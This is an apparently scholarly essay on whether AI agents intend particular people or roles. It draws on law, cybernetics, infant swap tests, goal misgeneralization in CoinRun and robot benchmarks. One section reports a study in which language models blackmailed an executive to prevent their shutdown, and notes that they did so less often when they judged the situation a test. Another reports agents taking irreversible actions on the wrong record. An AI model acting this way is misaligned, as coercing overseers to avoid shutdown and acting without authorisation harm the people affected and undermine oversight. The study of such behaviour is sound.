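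Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin go further in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), treating AI programs as agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. In their view, the law should use objective standards, either by ascribing an intention regardless of what happened inside the program or by asking whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. If an agent harassed Ana, a court taking the second approach would ask whether its developer and user had done enough to prevent harassment. The court wouldn't need to know whether the agent was targeting Ana or the editor.

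This seems the better approach for compensating Ana, because her injury is the same either way and the court avoids a question nobody can yet answer reliably. It is less suitable where the law defines the wrong by an intention. Ashton's examples include spoofing, which means placing orders on a financial market while intending to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders.

To prove the civil wrong of deceit, a claimant must show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement and intended the claimant to act on it. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), company directors had issued a false prospectus to attract the first buyers of its shares. Peek relied on the prospectus when he later bought shares from someone else, and he lost his case against the directors because they hadn't meant it for later buyers. Suppose the agent sends a false legal claim to the editor's mailbox on Ana's last day,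 and Ben reads it the next morning and withdraws the article. If a court were willing to ascribe intentions to the agent, it would have to ask whether the agent meant the claim for Ana or for whoever was the editor.

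## Machines that reach a target without representing it

Many machines reach a target without representing it, and an agent that keeps writing to Ana might be one of them. A court that asked whether the agent meant its claim for Ana would be assuming that something in the agent represents her.

### The torpedo

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes of their own. The paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on a device meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was not a success.

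"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A clock doesn't qualify, because its hands don't move toward a final position. A gun doesn't qualify either, because someone can fire it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself, regardless of what its makers intended.

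A simple torpedo of this kind might have an underwater microphone on each side. It would work like this:

1. Noise from a ship's propellers reaches both microphones.
2. A circuit subtracts one loudness from the other. The difference is the error, and it is zero when the ship is straight ahead.
3. The circuit turns the rudder towards the louder side, further for a larger error.
4. As the torpedo turns, the error shrinks and the rudder straightens.
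5. If the ship moves, the error returns and the process repeats.

Engineers call this negative feedback, because the effects of the machine's behaviour come back to it as a signal that reduces the error. If the corrections are too large, however, the error grows. Suppose the torpedo is 10 degrees off course. If each correction removes half the error, the error falls to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings 15 degrees to the other side, then 22.5 degrees back, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-chasing machine that fails this way, and compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

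Inside the torpedo, only the difference in loudness varies with the ship. An echo could make that difference misleading, so one might say it represents, in a very small way, the direction of a noise, but it doesn't represent the ship. If a louder ship crosses its path, the torpedo will follow that one, and nothing in its circuit will register the change of target. Allied ships in the Second World War exploited this by towing noisy decoys.

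Some feedback systems also predict. An amoeba moves towards whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. A machine that predicts like this needs an estimate of its target's position and speed, which can be wrong. But the estimate is of whatever produced the latest readings, so if two aircraft cross between readings, the machine may start by tracking one and end up tracking the other.

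### Goals that aren't there

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that the earlier paper's definition of behaviour covers a motionless object as long as the things around it are moving. He also assumed that "correlation" meant only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a tree has reached a final condition with respect to another object, so the definition seems to include far too much.

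Requiring the system to correct its course doesn't solve this problem. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any small push, but nobody thinks it has a goal, as Bedau remarks in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. One proposed fix requires at least two independent forces that restore the system to its goal. Bedau replies that a pendulum with a steel bob hanging over a magnet has two such forces, gravity and magnetism, but is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. He thinks these accounts fail because they try to define goals without mentioning that anything is good or bad.

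In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*). They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It might make none on an empty road. But if the man walks into a crowd of people dressed like him, a driver who hates him will look for his face, while a simple steering mechanism will follow whoever gives the strongest signal. A machine that had stored the man's face could look for it too, so the difference depends on how much information about him the driver or machine has kept.

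Taylor also objected that people pursue things that don't exist. An alchemist can spend his life looking for the philosopher's stone, although it sends him no signals. Israel Scheffler developed this difficulty of the missing goal object in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). It is related to Brentano's puzzle about thinking of what doesn't exist. A torpedo circling in an empty sea seems to be seeking a ship, but no ship is guiding it. Taylor himself held that purposive behaviour depends on desire and belief, though he allowed that the belief could be tacit, like a man's belief that his chair will hold him.

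The most obvious defence of the feedback account appeals to what the system would do if a target appeared. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, tests this on Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. On this defence, the cat is after a mouse because it would chase one that came out. But perhaps, if a mouse came out, the cat's owner would offer it salmon at that moment and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if someone put one down, though it isn't crouching there for cream. Tugby doubts that anyone can exclude such cases without listing endless exceptions or making the definition trivial. Another defence is that the goal is whatever the system represents internally, but it is hard to believe that very simple systems represent anything.

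Even a repaired version of the first defence would identify at most a kind of target. The torpedo in the empty sea would chase any ship that made enough noise. The captain who fired it may have had one ship in mind, but nothing about the torpedo singles out that ship. A feedback system can be directed at a particular thing only while that thing is there to guide it. An agent searching for Ana is different even before it finds any trace of her, because it has at least her name.

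### The bee that is chasing me

In 1987, Philip Agre and David Chapman described a program that plays the video game Pengo. The player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can crush a bee by kicking a block so that it slides into the bee, and the bees can kick blocks at the penguin. A conventional AI program of the time would have kept a symbol for each object, such as BEE-17, along with its coordinates, and used this information to plan.

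Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, had no such list. It represented things by their role in what the penguin was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me", "the block I am pushing" or "the bee on the other side of this block". Agre and Chapman called these indexical-functional entities, because the object each one picks out depends on the penguin's situation and goals. Pengi's visual system looked for objects that filled these roles, and a network of simple logic circuits used the results to choose the next move. For example, if there was a bee on the far side of a block beside the penguin, Pengi could kick the block, and the same rule applied to every bee and every block.

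Pengi's makers said it played rather badly, but it kept up with a fast game without making elaborate plans. It could not tell one bee from another in the same role. If a bee chases the penguin round a corner and loses it, and a second bee takes over, "the bee that is chasing me" now picks out the second bee. Pengi runs from it exactly as it ran from the first. A human player might want revenge on the bee that killed her penguin in the last round, but Pengi has no way to keep track of that bee. This limitation doesn't matter in Pengo because the bees are interchangeable.

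Pengi more plausibly represents things than the torpedo does, because it can be wrong about whether a bee is chasing the penguin or just flying past. One could even argue that, at a given moment, its state is about the particular bee its visual system has found. But the state is about that bee only while the bee keeps its role. Similarly, if an agent works with "the person who hasn't answered me yet", its state would switch from Ana to Ben if Ana replied and Ben became the one who hadn't.

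### Following without describing

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that human vision can keep track of an object whatever its role or appearance. In an experiment he published with Ron Storm in 1988, people watched identical crosses on a screen. A few flashed to mark them as targets, and then all the crosses moved unpredictably. When the movement stopped or something flashed again, the participants had to say whether the event involved a target. People can usually follow about four or five objects in experiments like this.

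Viewers can't track the targets by remembering their appearance or positions, since all the crosses look the same and the targets keep moving. Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system assigns each target an index that stays attached as the target moves. He compared an index to a finger resting on an object. A finger can stay on a moving coin without conveying what the coin is worth or who owns it. The nearest equivalent in language is the word "that".

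Pylyshyn later gave each target its own label at the start and asked people at the end which was which. They could still pick out the targets, but were much worse at matching them to their labels. So someone can follow four individuals and still lose track of which is which. Similarly, a security camera could keep three visitors in view as they cross a lobby, but swap the names that the receptionist typed in when they arrived.

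An index is more than Pengi had, because it stays on the same object even when another object takes over that object's role. But it contains no information about the object that could be true or false. It can go wrong only by switching to a different object, for instance when two crosses pass close together. That makes it hard to place among the four claims about an agent and its target. It tracks one individual and could plausibly be part of a thought about that individual, but a thought also needs something that the thinker takes to be true of the individual or wants to do to it.

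### When the object is out of sight

Indexes survive brief interruptions, such as when an object passes behind a post. A household robot must handle much longer ones. It may see a green mug in the kitchen, spend an hour charging in another room, and then be told to fetch that mug. The roboticists Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti named this the anchoring problem, the problem of creating and maintaining the link between a symbol in the robot's reasoning and the sensor data from the same physical object.

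In *An introduction to the anchoring problem* (2003), they describe a structure called an anchor, which connects three things:

- a symbol, such as "cup-22"
- a percept, meaning a set of measurements that the robot takes to come from one object
- a signature, which is the robot's current estimate of the object's properties, such as its colour and position.

The robot creates the anchor when it first finds an object that fits the description it has for "cup-22". While the mug is in view, the robot tracks it to keep the anchor up to date. To reacquire the mug after it has been out of sight, the robot uses the signature to predict where the mug should be and what it should look like, then searches for something that matches.

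If somebody swaps the mug for an identical one during that hour, the robot will bring the wrong mug. Its anchor connects "cup-22" with the mug it saw earlier, so it mistakes the new mug for that one. The torpedo couldn't make this mistake because it never had a record of the first ship. Anchoring is therefore the clearest case in this group of a machine representing a particular object, although the robot still depends on descriptions whenever it has looked away.

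Both mugs fit the signature equally well, so fit can't explain why the anchor was about the first one. It was about the first mug because that mug supplied the measurements, as with Recanati's mental files. After the swap, the record starts to combine measurements from both mugs, like notes that mix up details about two women named Ana.

### What a goal code can leave out

Agre and Chapman chose by hand what Pengi would register, but many later systems learn what information to keep about a goal. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, researchers train one system to reach many goals, giving it the current goal as part of its input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code together with a function that measures progress towards it. A goal can specify a single target point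 or be as general as finding "a red object or a wooden one", which any number of things could satisfy.

Some systems divide the work between a planner, which picks an intermediate goal, and a controller, which receives a code for that goal and chooses the next movement. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, ask what the code has to preserve. Let S be the situation, G the goal, A the best action and Z the code, which the system computes from S and G. The code is action-sufficient if

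- I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

The expression on the left is conditional mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It measures how much more someone who already knew the situation and the code would learn about the best action from being told the goal. If it is zero, the code contains everything about the goal that matters for choosing what to do. If it is greater than zero, the code has lost some of that information, and even unlimited training data can't make up for the loss.

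Engineers had often trained these codes for a different job, which was to predict the value V of a situation, meaning how good it is for reaching the goal. A code is value-sufficient if

- I(V; G | S, Z) = 0.

Hyeon and colleagues show that a code can be value-sufficient without being action-sufficient. In their example, an agent on a line of whole numbers can move one step left or right and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The value depends only on the distance to the goal, so a code that records just the distance is enough to predict the value perfectly, but not to choose which way to go.

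The table compares this distance code with a possible alternative that records only the direction (or that the agent has arrived). The agent is at position 5.

| Goal | Distance code | Direction code | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | left | left |
| 7 | 2 | right | right |
| 9 | 4 | right | right |

The distance code merges goals 3 and 7, which need opposite moves. If those two goals are equally likely, the code loses one bit of information about the best move. The direction code merges goals 7 and 9. If those are equally likely, it loses one bit about which goal the agent has, but nothing about the best move. The direction code is therefore action-sufficient, even though the controller that uses it can't distinguish goal 7 from goal 9.

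When the agent reaches position 8, goals 7 and 9 require different moves, and the direction code changes accordingly. Something must therefore compute a new code from the goal at every step. The planner might store the full goal, or a signal might keep arriving from the goal itself, as it does for the torpedo. So the whole system may be able to distinguish two goals even if its controller can't.

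Hyeon and colleagues also tested codes on simulated tasks in which a robot moves cubes. They gave the controllers perfect intermediate goals, so bad planning couldn't cause a failure. Controllers that used codes trained to predict value succeeded much less often than controllers that learned their codes while learning to act. The value estimates mostly rose along the best route, as they should, so they didn't cause the difference.

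A code based on distance can still distinguish goals if it includes enough distances. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, represent a goal by how long it takes to reach from every other situation. On the number line, goals 3 and 7 are both two steps from position 5, but from position 6, goal 3 is three steps away and goal 7 is one, so this code separates them. Park and colleagues prove that such a code is enough to choose the best actions. They also prove that two observations of the same underlying state get the same code, so the code leaves out irrelevant details such as background noise.

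What counts as irrelevant depends on how the designers describe the underlying state. Suppose the description includes a red cube on the left and an identical one on the right, but not which cube is which. Swapping the cubes then leaves the state unchanged, so goal pictures taken before and after the swap get the same code. A robot could therefore perform every task perfectly with nothing in its goal code that stands for either cube in particular.

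Whether a code is action-sufficient also depends on which cases come up. If Ana is the editor in every case a system learns from, then "press Ana" and "press the editor" always call for the same actions, and a code that doesn't distinguish them is still sufficient. The CoinRun agent was in this situation while the coin was always at the far right. If the editor changes in some cases and the system is supposed to keep pressing Ana, an action-sufficient code has to distinguish her from Ben. A system may also keep more information than its task requires, which researchers can check by examining its internal activity, as they have done with a network that solves mazes.

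### A name, a file path and an account number

A tool-using agent often maintains its link to a target by saving a short piece of text. The text's function depends on its type and on who does the tracking.

A file path specifies a place in a tree of folders. If an agent has noted that it should revise "articles/current.txt", and the newsletter's staff then save next week's article there, the agent will revise the new article. The path works like one of Pengi's roles, since it applies to whatever file is currently there. On Unix-like systems, a program that keeps a file open can keep using the same file even if someone renames it or puts another file at the old path. That open connection is much more like a visual index. But agents usually run a separate command each time they read or change a file, and each command looks up the path again.

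An account identifier tracks its target more reliably than a display name does. Discord, for example, gives each account a number that stays the same when the user changes their display name. An agent that has saved Ana's number can reach her account however often she changes her name, but Discord does the tracking. The agent has only the number and needn't notice the changes. If Ana hands the account over to Ben, the number will lead the agent to him.

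An agent that has only a name has to search for the person, and a search for "Ana Ruiz" may turn up several women. The agent then has to compare each one with its notes about the Ana it is looking for. Her name works like the symbol "cup-22", and the notes work like the signature. This is the closest the agent comes to anchoring, but only if it actually uses the notes. When a message signed "Ana" arrives from an unfamiliar address, an agent that checks it against its notes before replying is trying to reacquire one particular woman. An agent that accepts any message with the right name can be diverted to someone else, just as a louder ship diverts the torpedo.

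## Experiments that move, replace or remove the target

If a louder ship draws a torpedo away from the ship the captain chose, we can tell that the torpedo was following noise. Behaviour aimed at an individual looks the same as behaviour aimed at their place or job for as long as they stay in it, but researchers can deliberately separate the two with a swap test. They let a system act on its target, then move the target or put someone or something else in its position, and record whether the behaviour follows the original target or stays with the position.

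### A hand, a bear and a ball

The best-known swap test comes from research on infants. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a stage with a teddy bear on one side and a ball on the other. A hand repeatedly reached in and grasped the same toy in the same place until the infants lost interest. She then switched the toys out of the infants' sight. After the switch, the hand reached either to the old place, where it grasped the other toy, or to the new place, where it grasped the same toy as before.

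Infants usually look longer at what they don't expect. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though the hand moved exactly as before. Five-month-olds did the same, but less strongly. Both groups had apparently interpreted the reach as directed at the toy rather than at the left or right side of the stage.

The average looking times differ by two to three seconds. In *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, Guajardo and Woodward (2004) repeated the experiment and found that seven-month-olds looked for an average of 8.7 seconds when a bare hand took the other toy and 6.1 seconds when it reached for the old one in its new place. For twelve-month-olds, the averages were 8.1 and 5.4 seconds. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* describes a replication in which the averages were 9.57 and 7.30 seconds, and 19 of 24 infants looked longer at the reach for the other toy.

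These experiments measure what a watcher expects, not what the person reaching wants. Guajardo and Woodward found that the effect disappeared when the experimenter wore a metallic gold glove, although her hand did the same things. Researchers also disagree about why infants look longer. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003) suggest in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* that infants have often seen hands pick things up and carry them off. They may therefore expect the hand to turn up somewhere else with the same toy, and look less when it does. Researchers studying a machine can avoid this difficulty by recording what the machine does after the swap.

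Infants' responses also depend on what they see before the swap. Three-month-olds normally fail Woodward's test. *Open-Minded, Not Naïve* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2021) reports an experiment in which they looked for about 21 seconds whether the person reached for a different object or for the old one in a new place. In the next experiment, the two objects kept changing places beforehand while the person always reached for the same one, and three-month-olds then treated that object as his goal. Until the objects moved, the infants had no way to tell whether the person cared about the object or its location.

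### Would another doll do?

Woodward's test separates an object from its place, but it doesn't show whether the reach was for that particular bear or for any bear. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, point out that someone who reaches for a toothbrush at her own sink probably wants that particular toothbrush, while in a shop any toothbrush of the same type would suit her.

Researchers showed twelve-month-olds a woman who kept reaching for a doll and ignored a toy truck, or the reverse. Then they replaced both toys with a different doll and a different truck. The infants still looked longer when she switched from one kind of toy to the other, and the effect was as strong as with the original toys.

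In another experiment, the woman chose between two dolls or between two trucks, and always took the same one. When she then took the other, the infants looked no longer than when she took the usual one. A separate test confirmed that they could tell the toys apart. Spaepen and Spelke then let the infants watch the toys change places, so that they could follow each one, but this made no difference. The infants seem to have thought that she wanted a doll, but not one doll in particular.

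A test of whether a system is after one individual therefore needs two candidates of the same kind that would serve its purpose equally well. If an agent stops pressing Ana and doesn't start pressing the newsletter's printer, this shows only that it isn't after just anybody.

### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it. The agents had received a reward only for reaching the coin, but nothing in their training distinguished going for the coin from going to the end. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agents ran past it.

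*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that the training levels didn't have to cover every position. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level later went for coins anywhere in the level. Varying the target's position had a similar effect on the three-month-olds, except that the infants learned what somebody else's goal was, while the agents acquired a different goal.

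Counting how often an agent reaches its target can be misleading. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, and still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the researchers moved it. But a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, since an agent heading right will often run into it. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters. It didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. The same paper describes a method called ACE, in which an agent keeps learning in the changed levels without reward information. That agent did learn to pursue the coin.

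These agents were small networks that had learned a single game, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how a language model would behave. Even the successful ones pursued coins in general, because each level has its own coin and no agent had any reason to prefer one to another.

### Robots and missing objects

A more recent test used vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and several models had succeeded more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success rates fell as low as zero. Some models still made the grasping movement when an irrelevant object had replaced the target. The paper concludes that the high scores mostly reflected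 memorised connections between scenes and movements.

The path of a robot's arm is better evidence about its target than the size of the drop in its success rate. An arm that fails because the model can't handle the new scene may wave about or stop. If it instead moves smoothly to where the bowl used to be and closes on nothing, it was aiming for that place. A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), compares each model's performance with its own performance on unaltered tasks under the same conditions. This is a fairer way to measure robustness, but a drop in performance doesn't by itself show what the robot was aiming at.

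### The executive who planned a shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave language models a named target. Each model, working as an email assistant at an invented company, learned from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was going to shut it down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him 96 times, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so 80 times, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79 times.

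Anthropic varied the models' reasons for acting. In some versions of the experiment, a company's new strategy conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions. In others, the company planned to replace the model, and some versions included both. Either reason alone could produce harmful behaviour. When Anthropic removed both, the models almost always behaved well.

In another version, the instructions asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Believing that it was being tested may have made it behave better. Because Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, it's also possible that a model already inclined to leave Kyle alone was more likely to call the situation a test.

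Anthropic attributed the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the passage, which also describes models as "independently and intentionally" choosing harmful actions. Even if that description is right, the intention could have been about Kyle or about whoever was going to shut the model down. This question doesn't depend on the rates of harmful behaviour, which are a poor guide to current agents because the models tested are now several generations old.

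Kyle had planned the shutdown, could cancel it, and had a secret. A threat to him fits an intention about him in particular and an intention to stop whoever is in the way equally well. The versions without a conflict or a replacement are some evidence against hostility towards him, because Kyle was still there and the models left him alone. The models may still have had a de re intention about him as a means to an end, like the assistant who intends to telephone Ana on Tuesday because she is the editor.

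Testing whether Kyle mattered apart from his position would require a second executive. Kyle could hand the decision over to a colleague who has a secret of her own. A model that is only trying to prevent the shutdown should then target her. The model needs damaging information about both of them, because if it can embarrass only Kyle, it might keep threatening him to make him persuade her.

Anthropic also raised the possibility that models might act against a person or group that posed a threat only in the more distant future. It would be even harder to tell what such a model was targeting, because the same person might fit the description "whoever could block me later" for months, and there might never be a clear point at which the model would be expected to stop targeting him.

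### Two people with the same name

Agents that do ordinary work for a user often have to choose between people with the same name. This situation is closer to Spaepen and Spelke's two dolls, because the candidates are of the same kind and fit the same description.

*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule that an agent wrote for itself. The agent had tried to email two people called Kuznetsov using their names instead of their addresses, and the tool rejected the message. The agent then wrote that if several contacts match a name, it should pick the best match by exact name, city or how recent the contact is, and ask the user if it is still unclear. An agent following this rule would choose consistently, but if the address book had several contacts named Ana Ruiz, the most recent might not be the one the user meant.

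Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested the choice systematically in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026). In one of their sixteen tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. There may be one matching reservation or two, and the researchers varied what the agent's search showed. If there are two, the agent ought to ask which to cancel, because cancelling is irreversible and the user can't have meant both. The table shows how often agents acted without asking, as a share of runs across all the tasks. The "earlier agents" are 36 models from many developers, and the newest are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

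| What the search shows | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search gives no sign of a second Sophia Silva, the agent can't be blamed for acting as if there were only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between the two situations, it will act without asking just as often in one as in the other. A human assistant with the same search results would have the same problem.

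The count is more revealing, because an agent that had merely assumed there was only one Sophia Silva should stop when it learns that there are two, while an agent that would accept any Sophia Silva would carry on. The earlier agents often carried on. Most could report the count when the researchers asked them separately, but most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs, so overlooking the count doesn't fully explain their behavior. The newest models always opened the second record and then never acted.

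General caution could also make an agent stop. When Zhao and colleagues told the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorised, they acted after a count of two only 9% of the time, down from 54%, but they also acted less often when there was only one record. The newest models nearly always acted when there was one record and never when there were two. This suggests that they took the request to be about one of the two people, although they may have learned a procedure for ambiguous requests without having any thought about either person. More reasoning had a similar effect on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It opened the second record less than 10% of the time at low effort and more than 90% of the time at high effort, where it acted in fewer than 5% of runs with two records.

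A user's false claim about the other record could make agents more likely to act when they shouldn't. Among eighteen earlier agents that reliably acted when there was one record, the user's sentence "There is only one" raised the rate of acting after a count of two from 65% to 78%. The same kind of agent was much better at noticing false claims about the record it was about to change. When the user said a folder was empty but the record showed one item in it, the agents were much less likely to delete the folder than when the user didn't make the claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents checked claims about the record they were about to change but trusted claims about any other record.

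The researchers also tried this on a simulated shop, adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one talking to the agent. The shop's original search tool returned only the first match. When that was the added customer, thirteen earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. When the right customer came first, the earlier agents never changed the wrong account. They avoided the error because of the order of the records, though an observer who saw only those conversations might think they were good at identifying the customer.

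These errors stopped when the search asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, provided that the customer gave the right one. The agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name. This makes the shop safer, but the software, rather than the agent, is distinguishing the customers, much as Discord keeps track of Ana's account when she changes her display name.

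### A swap test on a person

None of these experiments replaces one person with another while an agent is trying to influence the first. The namesake tests come closest, but their agents only have to find the right person once, not decide whether to keep targeting her when her circumstances change. A test with such a replacement would be fairly easy to build, since the whole newsletter could be simulated.

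The agent would be asked to get the article withdrawn. After it had written to Ana a few times at the editor's mailbox, the researchers would make one of the changes below and tell the agent about it. The table shows whom the agent should write to next, depending on what it has been following.

| Change | The job | Ana herself | The name | The mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben becomes editor and takes over the mailbox | Ben | Ana | Ana | Ben |
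| Ana stays editor but moves to a new mailbox, and the designer gets the old one | Ana | Ana | Ana | The designer |
| Another Ana Ruiz becomes editor and takes over the mailbox | The new Ana | The old Ana | Either | The new Ana |
| The newsletter abolishes the job and closes the mailbox | Nobody | Ana | Ana | Nobody |

Ben's arrival alone can't show whether an agent that stays with Ana is following her or her name. The arrival of another Ana Ruiz can help show which, because both people have that name. An agent that turns to Ben might be following the job or just the mailbox, and the second change distinguishes these possibilities.

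An agent that keeps writing to Ana may know that she has left but fail to connect this with what it is doing, just as Zhao and colleagues' earlier agents could report a second record and still act as if it weren't there. The researchers could pause a copy of the run and ask who the editor is now. If the agent answers "Ben" but writes to Ana, they would still have to find out whether it means to write to her or is confused. They could give it a reason to state whom it is writing to and why before each message, though its explanation may not be reliable.

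Ana must also have lost any influence over the article. In half the runs, Ben should be the first editor and Ana his successor, just as half of Woodward's infants might see a hand take the bear and half see it take the ball. Otherwise, the agent could be writing to Ana because of something in her name or biography, whatever her job. The researchers would also need to know how often an agent writes to a former editor by accident, for instance by replying to the latest message in a thread, because accidental success can easily look like a goal, as CoinRun shows.

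An agent told to "get the editor to withdraw the article" should turn to Ben, while an agent told to "get Ana Ruiz to withdraw the article" should stay with Ana or explain that she can no longer do it. If agents behaved this way, the experiment would mainly show that they follow instructions. It would be more informative to let the agent choose its target, as Anthropic did when it left the models to decide what to do about Kyle. The researchers would ask only for the article to be removed, wait until the agent had picked somebody to pressure, and then give that person's job to somebody else.

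## Evidence from inside the models

If an agent keeps emailing Ana after Ben has replaced her as editor, its emails may not show whether it intends to reach Ana in particular or is just confused about who the editor is. Researchers who can examine the model's internal activity might be able to tell, for example by checking whether the model still represents Ana as the editor.

### Reading activity and changing it

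A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces activations for every piece of the text. To build a probe for the newsletter case, researchers would give the model several thousand short texts, half about a newsletter that Ana edits and half about one that Ben edits. They would record the activations and train the probe to identify the editor from them. If the probe also identifies the editor correctly for new texts, the activations contain that information.

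As with Othello-GPT, the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. To check that the probe isn't just reacting to particular words or learning the task on its own, researchers can compare it with a classifier that sees only the words and with a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels.

Intervening on the model's activations is a better test of whether it uses the information. Researchers could record activations while the model reads a text in which Ben is the editor, then copy them into a run on a text in which Ana is the editor. If the agent then writes to Ben, the copied activations help determine whom it writes to. If it still writes to Ana, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. A drastic edit can also put the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

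To answer "Where was the newsletter's editor born?", a model has to work out who the editor is and then recall that person's birthplace. *Before the Word* (2026) reports that Biran and colleagues found that models take the first step in early layers and the second much later. They corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers by copying activity from a later layer back into an earlier one. In those cases, the model had apparently identified the right person but had too few layers left to use that information.

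### Linking names to facts

An agent that deals with several people has to link each name to the right facts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models do this within a single text. One of their examples amounts to "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. A model could find the answer in three ways:

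- The positional mechanism notes that Tim is in the fourth group and takes the food from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains "Tim" and takes the food from it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads straight to the word "tea".

The pointer is useful for answering "Who loves tea?" The model reads from left to right, so when it processes "Tim" it hasn't reached "tea" yet and can't store the drink alongside the name. It needs another way to get from "tea" back to "Tim".

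Since all three mechanisms give the answer "tea", Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on another text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activity at the end of that question into the run on the original text. The mechanisms now predict different answers:

| Mechanism | What the copied activity carries over | Answer about the original text |
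|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie | Pie |

Experiments of this kind on nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed that the models use all three mechanisms. The balance between them depended on how many people the text mentioned. In a small model reading about twenty people, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that the copied position indicated. The names and pointers partly made up for the weaker effect of position. A formula combining all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

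These results suggest that an agent with a long list of contacts might attribute to Ana a detail about the person listed next to her. They don't show what happens if the list contains two women called Ana, because every name in these texts was different. Looking up the name can't determine which Ana the agent needs. Her position in the list could, but position is least reliable in the middle of a long list. Even perfect links within one text would not amount to a mental file, which must keep collecting information about the same person from one text to the next.

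### People the model knows about

During training, a model reads a great deal about some people and nothing about most others. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes internal features that indicate whether a model recognises a particular entity, such as an athlete or a film. The researchers found these features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. By changing the features, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown entities it would otherwise have refused to discuss.

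The features clearly affect what the model does, but a feature that means "known" is active for thousands of people. It is like finding a face familiar without knowing whose it is. The feature also reflects what the model learned in training, so an agent could have a page of notes about Ana while its model marks her as unknown.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons through which a model retrieves facts about one particular person or thing. They took 200 well-known people, places and other entities and gave seven models phrases about each, such as "the origin of Donald Trump" and "the role of Donald Trump". For each entity, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently.

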